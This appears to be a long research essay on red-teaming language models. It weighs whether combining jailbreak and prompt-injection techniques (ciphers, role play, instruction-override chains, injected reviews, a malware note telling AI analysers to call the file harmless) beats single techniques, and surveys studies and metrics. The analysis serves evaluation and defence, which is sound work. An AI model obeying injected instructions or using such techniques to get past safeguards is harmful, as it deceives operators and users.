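*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a toolkit from the security company Dreadnode with more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. Multiplying these gives 45 × 450 × 130 = 2,632,500 combinations. But a scorer is a judge, so only the attacks and transforms affect what the tester sends, and they give 45 × 450 = 20,250 pairs.

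Suppose a shop's assistant replies to an attack with a customer's phone number. One scorer could check the reply for personal data, another for leaked passwords and a third for signs of an unsafe tool call, giving the tester three measurements of one attack. A tester could save the replies to all 20,250 attacks and run every scorer on them without contacting the target again. Dreadnode's users can also join scorers with logical operators, for example by requiring two scorers to agree. There are 8,385 possible pairs among 130 scorers, but using them doesn't require sending any more prompts.

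Scorers that guide adaptive attacks are an exception. The attacker model generates its next prompt based on the score, so changing the scorer can change the sequence of prompts. The scorer is then part of the attack's configuration, and it is reasonable to count it as a setting. Multiplying every attack by all 130 scorers would still be a mistake, because many of them are unrelated to the objective.

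Even 20,250 is too high for an ordinary chatbot, because four of the attacks are for conventional machine-learning models such as image classifiers, and some transforms need an image, a sound file or a connected tool. The figure also omits combinations that use more than one transform. If all 450 transforms could follow one another, there would be 90.7 million chains of up to three steps. That is about 375 times PyRIT's 242,235, although the list of transforms is only seven times as long.

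### How the catalogues grow

New entries come from many places, including users. The taxonomy's technique number 70 was the first from an outside contributor. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* covers more than 220 named techniques, up from more than 185 in an earlier version. In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 new ones at once. Dreadnode's toolkit has also grown since the May paper. In October it gained several families of attacks that use the internals of an open model on the tester's own computer (Dreadnode, *Release Notes*, 2026).

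Developers also copy techniques from each other. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, Microsoft released PyRIT 1.0.0 in July 2026 with techniques ported from garak. Dheekonda and colleagues include selected PyRIT converters among their 450 transforms. Adding up the catalogues of several tools would therefore count some techniques two or three times.

Research papers are another source of techniques, but implementing them takes effort. A technique's description may be spread over the main text, an appendix and a code repository, and the prompts alone may not show the order of the steps or the conditions for using them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automates the job with three AI agents. A planner extracts the paper's prompt templates word for word and consults the original code, where it exists, for missing details. A coder then writes a module that runs in a shared test system. An auditor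 checks the code line by line against the plan, because a small change to a template or to the order of steps can alter how an attack behaves.

*Paper2Skill* describes a way to add attacks without writing new code for each one. A language model reads the paper describing the attack and records the method in a standard form, which lists its steps in order, the conditions for using it, the parts that can vary and the passages that support each claim. Software checks this record for gaps. Fixed rules then convert it into a "Skill", a reusable package of instructions and templates, without another call to a model. For each test, a model combines the Skill with an objective and writes either one message or a fixed series of messages.

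The team built 30 Skills from 30 studies. Nine use a single message, and 21 use a scripted conversation. All the user's messages are prepared before the conversation starts, so a method that adapts to the target's replies needs additional code. Several of the 30 studies are about combining techniques, including h4rm3l and Bugnot and colleagues' study of chains. Each of these studies is one entry in the library, although it covers many combinations.

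*Paper2Skill* builds entries with few tokens, averaging 33,166 per paper, including failed attempts, on a sample of six papers. *Jailbreak Foundry* averaged 3.86 million per attack on a different sample of 12, about 116 times as many, though it produced runnable code for each one. Using a Skill to write the prompts for one objective and one target took about 70,000 tokens, more than twice as many as building the Skill. As a library grows, the number of tokens needed to test everything in it therefore rises much faster than the number needed to build it.

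Converted attacks are not always faithful to their sources. In a check of 30 Skills from ten papers, fidelity averaged 88 out of 100, based on how much of each Skill was correct and how many of the paper's core facts it kept. One Skill in ten had a severe error. Skills generated without the standard record averaged 69, and almost a quarter had severe errors. The two groups may not have had the same source material or model settings, so the record might not explain the whole difference.

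Which parts of a paper the model receives also affects the success rate. In another experiment, with nine papers, attacks based on the opening part of a paper succeeded in 33% of cases, compared with 61% when the same number of characters came from the beginning, middle and end. This is consistent with the idea that important details are scattered through a paper.

For six methods, *Paper2Skill* compared its attack success rates with those in the original studies. The averages were almost identical, at 72.65% and 72.86%, but the results for individual methods varied widely. One method's rate rose from 28% to 65.5%, and another's fell from 87% to 53%. Each comparison used a single run, and the samples and judging procedures sometimes differed, so conversion errors may not be the only cause of the gaps. Still, two libraries that list the same technique may contain attacks of very different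 strength.

### Why nobody can run every variant

Each test pairs a variant with an objective. Testing even the lower figure of 10^8 variants against all 360 of Timm and colleagues' objectives would require 3.6 × 10^10 requests, which would take about 114 years at ten requests a second. The plain product, 6.1 billion variants, would take about 6,900 years at the same rate.

These figures assume one request per test. Follow-ups need more than one, and a careful tester would repeat each test because the same prompt can fail and then succeed. Running each test five times would take 570 years instead of 114. Timm and colleagues also use three automated evaluators to judge each reply, so running every test just once would require 108 billion evaluations.

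More computers would shorten the run but wouldn't make it cheaper. At 10,000 requests a second, a single pass would finish in about six weeks, if the provider allowed that much traffic. At one cent per request, it would cost $360 million, not including the cost of judging the responses. Testing a single objective at the original speed would take only 116 days but couldn't identify universal jailbreaks, which have to work on most objectives in a domain.

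The attack space would keep growing during the run. One new augmentation that could be combined with every existing variant would double the number of variants and add another 114 years. Timm and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to run even 1,500 variants against all 360 objectives on four models, which would have taken about 2.2 million tests.

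## The case for testing many combinations

A toolset with 60 transforms needs only 60 variants to test each one alone. Advocates of testing many combinations think this is not enough. They argue that attackers make new attacks by recombining known parts, that defences become tuned to familiar wordings, and that a filter that stops two techniques separately may miss them when they are combined.

### How a pair can work when both parts fail

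Suppose the shop's support assistant, which can look up customers' phone numbers, has two filters. One blocks messages that ask for a phone number, and the other blocks replies that contain a long series of digits. If a tester disguises the request, it gets past the first filter, but the second blocks the reply. If the tester asks openly for the number spelled out in words, the first filter blocks the request. Each technique fails alone, but combining them gets past both filters.

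Filters usually make mistakes at some rate, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose each filter lets through 1% of unaltered attacks. One technique raises that rate to 50% for the first filter, and another does the same for the second. If the filters err independently and the model always complies, each technique alone succeeds 0.5% of the time and the pair succeeds 25% of the time. A tester who runs each technique 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no successes in 200 tests, while 100 tests of the pair would produce about 25 successes.

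Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that separate filters for prompts and replies let through more attacks than one filter that read the whole exchange. But such attacks tended to make the model's answers worse.

The calculation assumes that the two techniques don't interfere with each other. A disguise that the model can't read, for example, would keep any technique combined with it from working. Interference seems to be common, since few of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tried worked better than either technique alone.

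### Evidence about attackers and defences

Skilled attackers combine techniques, as the stacked jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* show. The paper's 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, British and American government testers, and academic papers, and 19 of them use ciphers. Timm and colleagues also say that a jailbreak usually combines several techniques. McHugh cites a survey of 36 studies and incidents that divides attacks into stages, such as gaining access, spreading and stealing data. Attacks in 2023 covered two or three stages, while a substantial share of those up to early 2026 covered four or more.

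However, people tend to report attacks that worked. Collections like these show that successful attackers often combine techniques, but give little idea of how often the same combinations fail.

The evidence about defences is mixed. Many applications put a classifier, called a detector, in front of the model to block prompts it scores as attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, one detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the detector on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, so the detector got the order wrong about 22 times as often. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features Fomin examined were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets,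 so a detector can apparently score well partly by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that caught more than 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. A simpler detector based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, so a drop this large isn't inevitable. Their strongest detector also blocked almost a third of harmless prompts that touched on security, which suggests that it had learned to flag the topic as well as attacks.

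But the detector that did so badly on programming vocabulary caught about 99% of attacks disguised with leetspeak, look-alike letters or invisible characters, all of which had been in its training data. For advocates of combining techniques, this is a reason to distrust single-technique tests, because a detector trained on a toolset's catalogue will produce reassuring results when tested on the same catalogue. These experiments don't show whether unfamiliar arrangements of those disguises would get past the detector, since they mainly changed the source or subject of the prompts and did not compare combined techniques with the same techniques used alone.

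### Splitting an injection into components

To test new arrangements systematically, a tester needs a way to describe the old ones. McHugh's component model, published in August 2026, divides a prompt injection into seven parts. Five belong to the text itself. The other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, describe how the text reaches the model and how the results get out. The bookshop attack, in which someone posts a review that makes a chatbot recommend a cookbook, would break down like this:

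| Component | Purpose | Bookshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Makes the text look like ordinary content | A plausible customer review |
| Delivery vector | Gets the text to the model, directly or indirectly | Indirect: the chatbot retrieves the review |
| Concealment | Hides the instruction from people, filters or the model | None |
| Context-break | Makes what follows look like a new instruction | A phrase implying that the review has ended |
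| Privilege escalation | Overcomes the model's refusal, or misuses a power it already has | Misuse of the power to recommend books |
| Payload | States what the attacker wants | Recommend the cookbook |
| Return channel | Carries results back to the attacker | None needed |

Some components are optional. An attacker who types a jailbreak into a chat window, for example, may need only a payload and a way to overcome refusal. One piece of text can also count as more than one component, since switching languages can both hide an instruction and mark where it begins.

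The labels depend on what the attacker is trying to do, so two reviews with no words in common can have the same record. McHugh gives rules to help analysts agree. Text is a carrier if it would still look like ordinary work without the malicious instruction, and concealment if someone has hidden or altered it to avoid notice. If an attack has several goals, such as finding out which tools are available and then reading files, the record lists them in order.

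Once a team has recorded its attacks in this form, it can look for missing combinations. Suppose it has recorded the bookshop review and a support ticket that makes an assistant e-mail a customer file to a stranger, but not a review that makes a chatbot e-mail a file. If the bookshop's chatbot has an e-mail tool, the team can hypothesize that the new payload will succeed in more than, say, 5% of attempts with the review's carrier and delivery vector. It can then change only the payload and measure the success rate. A list of complete prompts would not reveal the gap, because it has no separate entries for carrier and payload.

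There are many such gaps. Four of the fields have short lists of values: two delivery vectors, four options for privilege escalation, six types of payload and seven return channels. Together, these allow 2 × 4 × 6 × 7 = 336 combinations, even if each attack has only one goal. McHugh fills in the record for four published cases. Some of the remaining combinations make little sense, such as stealing data with no channel to send it through, but many are plausible.

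Deciding when a hypothesis has failed is harder. In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported a malware sample containing a message that told any AI system analysing it to declare the file harmless. The message didn't work on the models Check Point tried. McHugh still thinks the combination is worth looking for, because a better-written message might work. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means one failed test can't rule out a combination, and it is unclear how many would.

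McHugh recommends recording a range of expected success rates instead of a yes or no, and leaves measuring how components relate to success to future work. So testers can use the model to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't yet give them much reason to expect one to succeed more than another.

### What people tried in 1,364 conversations

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, recorded failed attacks as well as successful ones. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack a small language model, mostly in Italian. The nine tasks included eliciting biased statements, extracting harmful information and getting the model to reveal a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The team then labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand and grouped these techniques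 into seven families.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: gradual escalation or false premises | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload: distracting or complicated tasks | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict: competing instructions | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation: claims of special access | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
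| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Ready-made automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Most conversations had more than one label, so one conversation can appear in several rows. Every family of techniques did better than asking without a technique. The families in the middle are too close to rank with confidence, especially since tasks varied in difficulty and the students did not use every technique equally often on each task.

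The study is good evidence that people combine techniques, but weaker evidence that combining them helps. The totals in the table imply that successful and failed conversations both used just under two families on average. If adding families generally made attacks much stronger, the successful conversations should have used more than the failed ones.

The best combinations did about as well as the best single techniques. The most effective pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), and a well-known template that combines several techniques succeeded in 7 of 22 (32%). Two techniques used alone succeeded in 12 of 41 (29%) and 12 of 36 (33%). With only 20 conversations, the pair's true success rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. It was also the best of many pairs, so luck probably raised its observed rate.

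These comparisons may understate how well combinations work. If students added a second technique only after a refusal, harder conversations would have ended up with more labels. But the most skilled students may have combined techniques more often, which would have the opposite effect. The students chose their own techniques, so the data can't separate these effects.

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their labels helped a model detect jailbreaks. GPT-5 recognised 60 of 91 successful jailbreaks without the list of families and techniques, and 71 with it. McHugh cites this result as support for structured labels in general. The result shows that labels can help a model recognise attacks people have already made, which is easier than predicting which untried combination will work.

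### Attacks written as programs

A computer can try combinations far more systematically than a room of students. The best-known early attempt at this is h4rm3l, a small programming language presented in *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024). Its basic parts, called primitives, are functions that take a piece of text and return another. One might translate a request, another encode it, and a third place it in a role-play. An attack is a program that applies several primitives in order, with settings for each.

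One primitive adds any text before or after a prompt, and another runs any code that turns one string into another. In principle, the language can therefore express any attack that consists of rewriting a prompt.

Writing attacks as programs also makes it possible to search for good ones. In each round, a language model is given 15 example programs and writes up to 20 new ones. The software tries each new program on five forbidden requests, and a judge scores the replies. Programs that score above the average for the current pool of examples are added to it and can be used as examples in the next round.

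Doumbouya and colleagues compared choosing the examples at random, favouring those whose descendants had done well, and favouring those that had done well themselves. The last worked best. This method draws each example's priority at random from a distribution with mean *s* and variance *s*(1 − *s*)/(λ*t* + 1), where *s* is the example's success rate, *t* is the round and λ is a constant. In early rounds the variance is large, so weak examples have a reasonable chance of being chosen. As *t* grows, the variance shrinks and the search concentrates on the strongest examples.

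The experiments produced 15,891 new attacks against six models, all of which are now several generations old. In a separate test with 50 requests, the highest success rate ranged from 44% to 94% depending on the model. The new attacks beat the best published ones in the comparison by 10 to 50 percentage points. Anthropic noticed the harmful traffic and added filters to the team's account, so the results for its two models aren't comparable with the rest. When the judge called a reply harmful, human annotators agreed 72% of the time.

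Across 10,460 of the attacks, success generally rose with the number of primitives. This is evidence for combining primitives, but the programs weren't a random sample, because the search kept copying from whatever had already worked. Longer programs may have done better because they contained stronger primitives or more refined wording. A fairer comparison would remove a primitive from a program and rerun the program on the same requests.

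Many of the scores were also rough. The team counted 2,656 attacks as successful because they had an estimated success rate of at least 40%, or two successes in five tries. An attack with a true rate of 20% would pass that test about a quarter of the time. The best attacks on one model were also often much weaker on another, so a tester can't assume that a paper's best combinations will work on a different product.

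In October 2026, *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built on this approach by converting 47 published attacks, including h4rm3l, into programs that an AI agent could edit. The agent revised single attacks, combined pairs of attacks and invented new ones. It kept a revised or combined attack only if that attack did better than those it came from, and an invented attack only if it did better than related ones.

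Combining two attacks raised the success rate by an average of 10.7 percentage points above that of the stronger one. Revising single attacks raised their average success rate by 28.5 points, from 18.8% to 47.3%. These gains aren't directly comparable, since most of the original attacks were weak and had more room to improve. On new requests, across seven models, the three leading combinations averaged an 85% success rate, compared with 73% for the five leading revisions and 38.5% for the five leading originals. But the strongest attack in that test was a revision, at 88%. So combining attacks seems to help when a capable agent does it with feedback, though improving a single attack can work just as well.

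### Whether frequent combination justifies broad testing

Attackers may combine techniques out of habit, because the techniques are easy to find, or because one has failed and they are trying everything. None of these reasons means that the combination caused an attack to succeed. Combining two techniques has helped only if the pair does better than the stronger technique alone, on the same requests and with the same number of tries.

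Advocates can reply that testing many combinations is worthwhile even if most of them don't help. An attacker can discard a hundred failures and keep the one that works, so the average result is a poor guide to the danger. With 60 transforms there are 3,540 ordered pairs. If only one pair in a hundred were much stronger than either transform alone, there would still be about 35 such pairs, and a tester who tried only single transforms would find none of them. This reasoning is sound, but the case then depends on how common such pairs are and how much harm they do.

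A separate objection is that a tool can have a large attack space without exploring much of it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that collects jailbreak tactics from real users, samples a few, and asks a model to rewrite a harmful request using them. Its public dataset has more than 13,000 tactics and 50,000 requests. Choosing two tactics and one request gives about 4.2 trillion possibilities, and any run can cover only a tiny fraction of them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that the WildTeaming system combines tactics at random and doesn't learn from its successes.

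One of the h4rm3l experiments supports this objection. Doumbouya and colleagues removed all the specialised primitives and left only the two general ones. Those two can express any rewriting of a prompt, so the attack space didn't shrink. Yet the 20 best attacks averaged less than 70% success after 80 rounds, whereas the best 20 from the full language had passed 80% by the tenth. The search did better when it had useful parts to combine.

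Advocates can accept this result because they recommend combining parts already known to be useful. They can add that no search will find a failure if the toolset cannot build the attack that triggers it. That is a good reason to let a toolset chain techniques, but chaining may not be enough. Ma and colleagues' agent could rearrange two procedures so that a step from one changed how the other worked. A tool that only applies finished transforms in sequence could not do this.

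Their results also suggest being cautious about discarding techniques that fail alone. They broke the 65 attacks they kept into 364 smaller mechanisms and found that the most frequently reused ones did not consistently appear in the strongest attacks. In one case, a combination overcame problems that remained when either of its sources was used alone. If that is common, a tester who runs every technique separately first and combines only those that succeed will save a lot of money but miss some of the pairs that broad testing is meant to find.

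## The case that most combinations add little

Sceptics doubt that such pairs are common enough to justify a broad search. Many of the variants a toolset can produce may not work, and those that do may repeat an idea the tester has already tried. A toolset with millions of variants could have only a few distinct ways to get a phone number out of a shop's assistant.

### How combinations fail

One transform can undo another, as when a paraphrase removes the dashes an earlier step inserted. In other pairs, both changes survive but garble the request so badly that the target answers a different question. A pair can also succeed less often than one of its techniques alone. Suppose a role play succeeds in 60% of attempts, deliberate misspelling in 10%, and the two together in 45%. The pair looks like a large gain when compared only with misspelling, but the tester would have done better using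 just the role play.

A crude judge can count a reply to a garbled request as a successful attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data and sent them to three open models. When the judge accepted any reply that lacked a standard refusal phrase, it counted 96% of the 150 cases as successes. When a language model also scored how specific and convincing the reply was, the figure fell to 2.7%. Of 50 replies checked from one model, 31 were just the request translated back into English.

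Optional additions can also fail to improve an attack. Timm and colleagues calculated the "marginal lift" of individual components, which is the success rate of the random variants that include a component minus the rate of those that don't. Five components that their expert left out had a lift near or below zero. Five augmentations with no effect would still multiply the number of variants by 2^5, or 32.

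### All 132 ordered pairs of twelve transforms

Bugnot and colleagues measured how often chaining helps. They built twelve transforms, including translation, a cipher, scattered symbols, fiction, role play, claims of special authority and false premises. Each one instructs a language model to rewrite a request. The team applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and tested the results on three models, for a total of 205,920 attacks. The second transform rewrote the first one's output, and the process did not use the target's replies to improve the attacks.

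Most of the transforms were weak when used alone. Their average success rate was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model. Two of them never got above 0.4%, while the strongest succeeded in 47% to 70% of attempts.

A pair had to pass two tests. The first is completeness, which means that both changes survive in the final prompt. To check this, Bugnot and colleagues gave each transform its own classifier, a language model that looks for that transform's traces. The second is validity, which means that the pair succeeds more often than either part alone:

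rate(A then B) > max(rate(A), rate(B))

An attack counted as successful only if one classifier judged the reply unsafe and another judged that it did what the original request asked.

Many pairs did badly on completeness. On one model, the median pair left traces of both transforms in only 134 of the 520 prompts (26%). Chains that began by scattering symbols through the text mostly scored zero, because the symbols interfered with the second transform and left little trace of it. Transforms that changed the argument of a request survived better, and one of them averaged about 420 complete prompts per pair. For each model, Bugnot and colleagues then discarded every pair below the median, which left about 66.

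Attacks often failed even when both changes remained in the prompt. One group of chains combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a transform that altered the wording. Both changes were present in an average of 338 prompts per pair, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs passed both tests, or about 7 to 18 pairs. That is between 10% and 28% of the roughly 66 pairs that reached the second test.

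The successes also transferred poorly between models. Some pairs passed on two models, but Bugnot and colleagues found none that consistently improved on its parts across all three. For the 11 pairs that begin with one particular transform, their results show gains for seven pairs on one model, two on another and one on the third. One of those pairs appears as a gain on every model, but it probably improved only on the weaker of its two transforms. Its second step is the strongest transform, and the team also reports that chains ending with that transform did worse than the transform alone.

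### How far to trust the result

The validity test makes no allowance for chance. Suppose a pair and the better of its two techniques both have a true success rate of 10%. Chance typically shifts the pair's measured rate by 2.6 percentage points with 134 prompts, and the single technique's rate by 1.3 points with 520. The pair will therefore pass about half the time, or about 40% of the time if the other technique is equally good. So some of the 7 to 18 successes may well be due to luck.

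But the same calculation supports the sceptics. If most of the 66 pairs had been as effective as the stronger of their two techniques, 40% to 50% of the pairs should have passed by chance. At most 28% passed, which suggests that many pairs were truly less effective than one of their techniques alone.

The test is especially unreliable for weak transforms. On two of the models, two transforms had no successes, so a pair made from them needed only one success to beat both, and that success could have been a single misjudged reply. The classifier that judged safety disagreed with human labels about 6% of the time on a separate dataset. That rate is higher than the success rates of several transforms, though requiring a second classifier to agree should have removed some of the mistakes.

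The comparison also uses different requests for pairs and single transforms. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's rate only on the requests where both transforms survived, but each single transform's rate on all 520. This biases the comparison toward pairs if the surviving requests are easier to get answered than the rest, and against pairs if they are harder. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against apples-to-oranges comparisons of this kind. Running each single transform on the same subset as the pair would have fixed the problem.

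Other choices probably made pairs look worse. Discarding everything below the median meant that about half of the pairs could not pass, however effective they were. A classifier may also fail to recognise a role play inside a cipher, even though a target that can decode the cipher would read it. An attack that obtains a phone number has also succeeded whether or not both changes are still visible.

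The target models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model, all old by late 2026. Bugnot and colleagues chose them because newer systems block weak attacks so uniformly that there would be little interaction to measure. The result on current models is hard to predict. They are better at decoding complicated prompts, which should reduce the damage one transform does to another, but they may also be better at recognising the request once they have decoded it.

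The study also tested no chains longer than two transforms. The same twelve transforms form 1,320 chains of three without repetition, and testing those would take 686,400 requests per model. A third transform might make the interference worse, or it might add an explanation for the target that makes the first two work.

These results don't contradict those of Ma and colleagues, whose agent raised success rates by combining attacks. That agent could rewrite two attacks to fit together and discard the failures, while the chains in these tests were blind. The total for an attack space also counts blind chains, so Bugnot and colleagues' result is more relevant for judging what a large total means.

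### What a few good pairs are worth

Advocates of broad testing can reply that seven good pairs are enough to justify looking for them. If the same proportions held for PyRIT's 3,906 two-step text chains, between about 200 and 550 would work better than either of their steps alone. Because results transfer poorly, testers also can't copy the list of good pairs from another model. Someone who tried ten of the 132 pairs at random would miss every good one 57% of the time if there were seven, and 22% of the time if there were 18.

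This reply is reasonable, but a pair can pass the validity test without being strong. A pair whose parts each succeed in 3% of attempts passes if it succeeds in 5%, even though the strongest single transform would still be a much better attack. A tester needs to know how many pairs beat the best attack already available.

A better argument for the advocates is that an average success rate doesn't show which objectives an attack achieves. If one variant achieves objectives 1 to 6 out of ten and a weaker one achieves objectives 5 to 8, running both achieves eight. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) calls this combined figure "union coverage" and reports it for three versions of an adaptive attack on 100 objectives. The best version alone succeeded on 69% of them against one small open model and 75% against another, while the three together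 covered 88% and 93%.

Some of that gain may come from more tries. Three versions get three chances at each objective, and repeating the best version three times would probably have raised its total too. To show that the versions complement each other, Maple and colleagues would need to compare them with three runs of the best version.

Their other experiment partly supports the sceptics. It used an attack that teaches the target an invented alphabet through examples and then makes the request in it. The team tested 36 variants, which differed in the number of examples and the number of letters left unchanged. On one model, the average variant succeeded on 16% of objectives, the best on 81%, and all 36 together on 100%. But the best variant left all 26 letters unchanged, so it didn't disguise the request. Six variants did this, and together they achieved 95 of the 100 objectives, so the 30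 variants that disguised the request added only five.

### Counting distinct attacks

When ten variants succeed, the tester needs to know whether they exploit ten weaknesses or one. Timm and colleagues estimate this with an effective sample size, which counts similar variants as less than one each. They first measure how much two variants overlap, using the Jaccard index:

*J* = components in both variants / components in at least one of them

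Two variants with nine components each, eight of them shared, have ten different components between them, so *J* = 8/10 = 0.8. Components that appear in every variant in the pool don't count. The effective sample size is then:

*N*_eff = (Σ *w*ᵢ)^2 / Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of variant *i*. The double sum in the denominator covers every ordered pair of variants, including each variant paired with itself (where *J* = 1). If all the variants have equal weight and nothing in common, *N*_eff is the number of variants.

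Take four variants with a weight of 1 each. Three are near-copies that overlap pairwise by 0.8, and the fourth overlaps each of them by 0.1. The numerator is 4^2 = 16. The denominator has three parts:

- each variant with itself: 4 × 1 = 4
- the near-copies with each other, in both orders: 6 × 0.8 = 4.8
- the fourth variant with the others, in both orders: 6 × 0.1 = 0.6

The total is 9.4, and 16/9.4 is about 1.7. The four variants therefore count as about 1.7 distinct attacks.

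In practice the weights are unequal, because Timm and colleagues set each one to the variant's estimated chance of passing a short first test and then a longer confirmation. Variants that fail have weights near zero, so the result describes the variety among successful variants rather than across the whole pool. The team also calculates a redundancy factor by dividing the effective size without overlap by the effective size with overlap. In the example it is 4/1.7, or about 2.35.

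They multiply their estimate of an attacker's costs by this factor, reasoning that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. That step is debatable, because someone who picks attacks at random will find one of ten versions just as soon as one of ten unrelated attacks. The difference probably matters more to the defender, who may be able to stop all ten versions with one fix.

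The effective size depends on how many variants of each idea there are, so it is not a literal count of ideas. One variant of each of two unrelated ideas gives an effective size of 2. If the tester adds two exact copies of the first variant and weights all the variants equally, the effective size drops to 1.6. With eight copies instead of two, it drops to 1.2, although there are still two ideas.

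The effective size also has a ceiling. If every two variants in a pool overlap by 0.25, it can never exceed 1/0.25 = 4, even with a billion variants. Random selections from one short list easily overlap that much. If two testers each pick about half of the same 21 augmentations at random, they will share about a third of their combined choices. By this harsh standard, the billions of variants counted earlier amount to very few distinct attacks.

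Shared components are also an imperfect guide to whether two attacks work the same way. Two differently worded personas may exploit the same weakness but count as separate components. Two variants that differ in one component may count as near-copies even if that component decides whether the attack succeeds. The index also ignores order, so "paraphrase, then encode" and "encode, then paraphrase" overlap completely. This didn't affect Timm and colleagues, who allowed only one transform per variant, but it would matter for long chains.

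Researchers also measure variety from the text of the prompts. *OpenRT* (2026), which describes another open-source toolset, gives each attack method a diversity score. Methods in which models write and revise prompts scored up to 0.82. Several methods based on templates or encodings scored about 0.1 or less, and three methods scored below 0.001 because they produced almost the same prompt for every request. More varied prompts didn't always succeed more often. One method with a score of 0.17 succeeded in 97.5% of cases against a recent model, while another with a high score succeeded in 11%.

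An attacker's prompts can also become less varied as it improves. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes training an attacker model and comparing its prompts after each update. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the average distance between prompts written for the same objective. In one run, the distance after 24 updates was 64% of the untrained attacker's. A thousand prompts from the trained attacker would therefore be less varied than a thousand from the untrained one.

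A simpler approach is to sort successful attacks into categories. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen findings belong to different categories. If eight of ten findings are fake reviews and two are fake support tickets, the index is 1 − (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.32. With two findings in each of five categories, it is 0.8. The index depends on which categories are used, so *ASPIRE* applies it separately to the harm caused, the method of injection and the place where the text entered.

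### Whether heavy stacking spoils the answer

A combination may get past a model's refusal and still produce a useless reply. If the model has to decode a cipher, play a role and answer in symbols, it may make mistakes that it wouldn't make when answering a plain question. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

It is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because few people can check the answers and nobody should publish them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They told some models not to answer questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse them. They also reworded sums about everyday objects as sums about bombs, which triggered a model's existing safety training. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers and checked whether the answers were right.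 The tax is the share of normal accuracy that disappears:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

A fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures damage to the answers the attacker receives.

The largest tax, or share of accuracy lost to an attack, was 92%. One model normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, but an attack that used a second model to rewrite the prompt removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving it at about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with sample exchanges. There was no clear relationship between how often an attack got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. The tax was about as high for a model with 405 billion parameters as for smaller models in the same family.

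*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reports much smaller losses on stronger models. The Anthropic team applied its 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

| Claude model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Average share lost |
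|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The last column averages the losses on the five tests, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the other two columns. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost 6% or less on four tests and about 25% on the fifth, which involved planning several steps of laboratory work. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 in this mode still scored higher on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

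The two studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken, but their experiments differed. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one older model family, while the Anthropic team compared successive models that differed in much more than size. The studies also used different jailbreaks. Multiple-choice tests limit the possible loss because an impaired model can still guess correctly, and trying ten ways of asking also lowers the measured loss. The newer result is the better guide to current models, though it covers only one developer's models.

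More complex jailbreaks still tended to reduce performance more. The rank correlation between the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt and the performance lost was 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The pattern held among attacks with ciphers and among those without. Part of the reason seems to be that weaker models couldn't decode the prompt. In a sample of transcripts from three models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

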